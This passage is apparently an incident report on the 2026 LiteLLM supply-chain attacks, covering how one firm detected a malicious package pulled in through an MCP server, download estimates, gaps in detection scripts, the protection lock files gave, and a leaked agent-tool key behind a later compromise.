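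The obvious record to check, the engineer's own project, was also clean. It used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and did not allow versions from 1.77.3 upwards. The evidence was in Cursor's log, which gave the time of the download, and in the installer's cache, which contained the malicious files. Checking the files against the package's own manifest would have found nothing wrong, because the manifest listed the malicious file with a correct hash.

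Deleting the cached files did not end the problem, because the engineer triggered the malicious package again by reopening Cursor later that day. A list of MCP servers with their start commands would have shown which server to disable first.

FutureSearch has since moved to a remote MCP server, so its users no longer run the server's packages on their own machines. This protects their laptops, but it also means they have no server files to hash.

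### How long the attack lasted

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because the engineer downloaded a fresh copy at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI says it received its first report of the malware at that same 79-minute mark.

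PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and FutureSearch counted 47,000 over a shorter period. An automated system can download the same package many times, so neither figure is a count of victims. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40 to 50 per cent of installations did not pin a version and so fetched the latest one. Many people could also have received LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages depend on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, and 2,054 of them (88 per cent) allowed the malicious versions.

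### How other firms found out

Most firms had no laptop crash to alert them, so they had to check after the public warning. Firms that match their inventories against published advisories, as they do for CVEs, could not start checking until 16:15, more than five hours after the first upload.

LiteLLM's instructions include the command "pip show litellm", which displays the version currently installed in one Python environment. They also include scripts, contributed by outside developers, that search the logs of automated build jobs on GitHub and GitLab for past installations.

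These logs are a makeshift history, and the scripts that search them can miss installations. The scripts cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so a firm that changed only the date would miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 21,000 of the 119,000 fell in those minutes. The scripts also look for the package's name followed by a single hyphen or equals sign. The installer uv normally prints two equals signs, so its logs could contain a malicious version that the scripts don't match.

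Firms with lock files or exact pins could more easily tell whether they were affected. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company's own audit found code repositories with lock files were completely protected. Giskard (2026), which also uses LiteLLM, reported that its commercial services were pinned to a clean version but that users of its open-source packages might have received a malicious one. Pinning also protected LiteLLM's official container image. Lock files and pins list components, as an inventory does, but they helped mainly by preventing the malicious versions from being installed.

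An inventory did not provide the first sign of the attack, though it could help afterwards. Arnica's *How to check for impacted LiteLLM packages in your SBOM* suggests searching SBOMs for the two versions. It also warns that developers may have installed the package on machines outside the repositories that the firm tracks, which is close to what happened at FutureSearch.

A good list of components can also quickly show that a firm is unaffected. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM's code did not use that package, so the LiteLLM team could tell users that they were safe unless they had installed it separately.

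The best-known victim of the March attack is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports the company's statement that it was one of thousands of affected firms. Fortune (2026) reports that outside investigators were examining the breach. Mercor confirmed the incident about a week after the attack. By then, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the extortion group LAPSUS$ was claiming to have taken about 4 terabytes of data. The center says the intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. If so, removing the malicious package would not have been enough to keep them out.

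### The key LiteLLM did not replace

After the March attack, LiteLLM isolated its build steps and began signing its container images. The October attackers got around these defences by using LiteLLM's own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious code and to approve it.

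The master key belonged to an internal tool that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Martin reports that the company noticed the mistake in May and removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. If the tool already held that token in May, an inventory entry listing the credentials the tool could access would have shown LiteLLM how much access the exposed key gave, five months before anyone used it.
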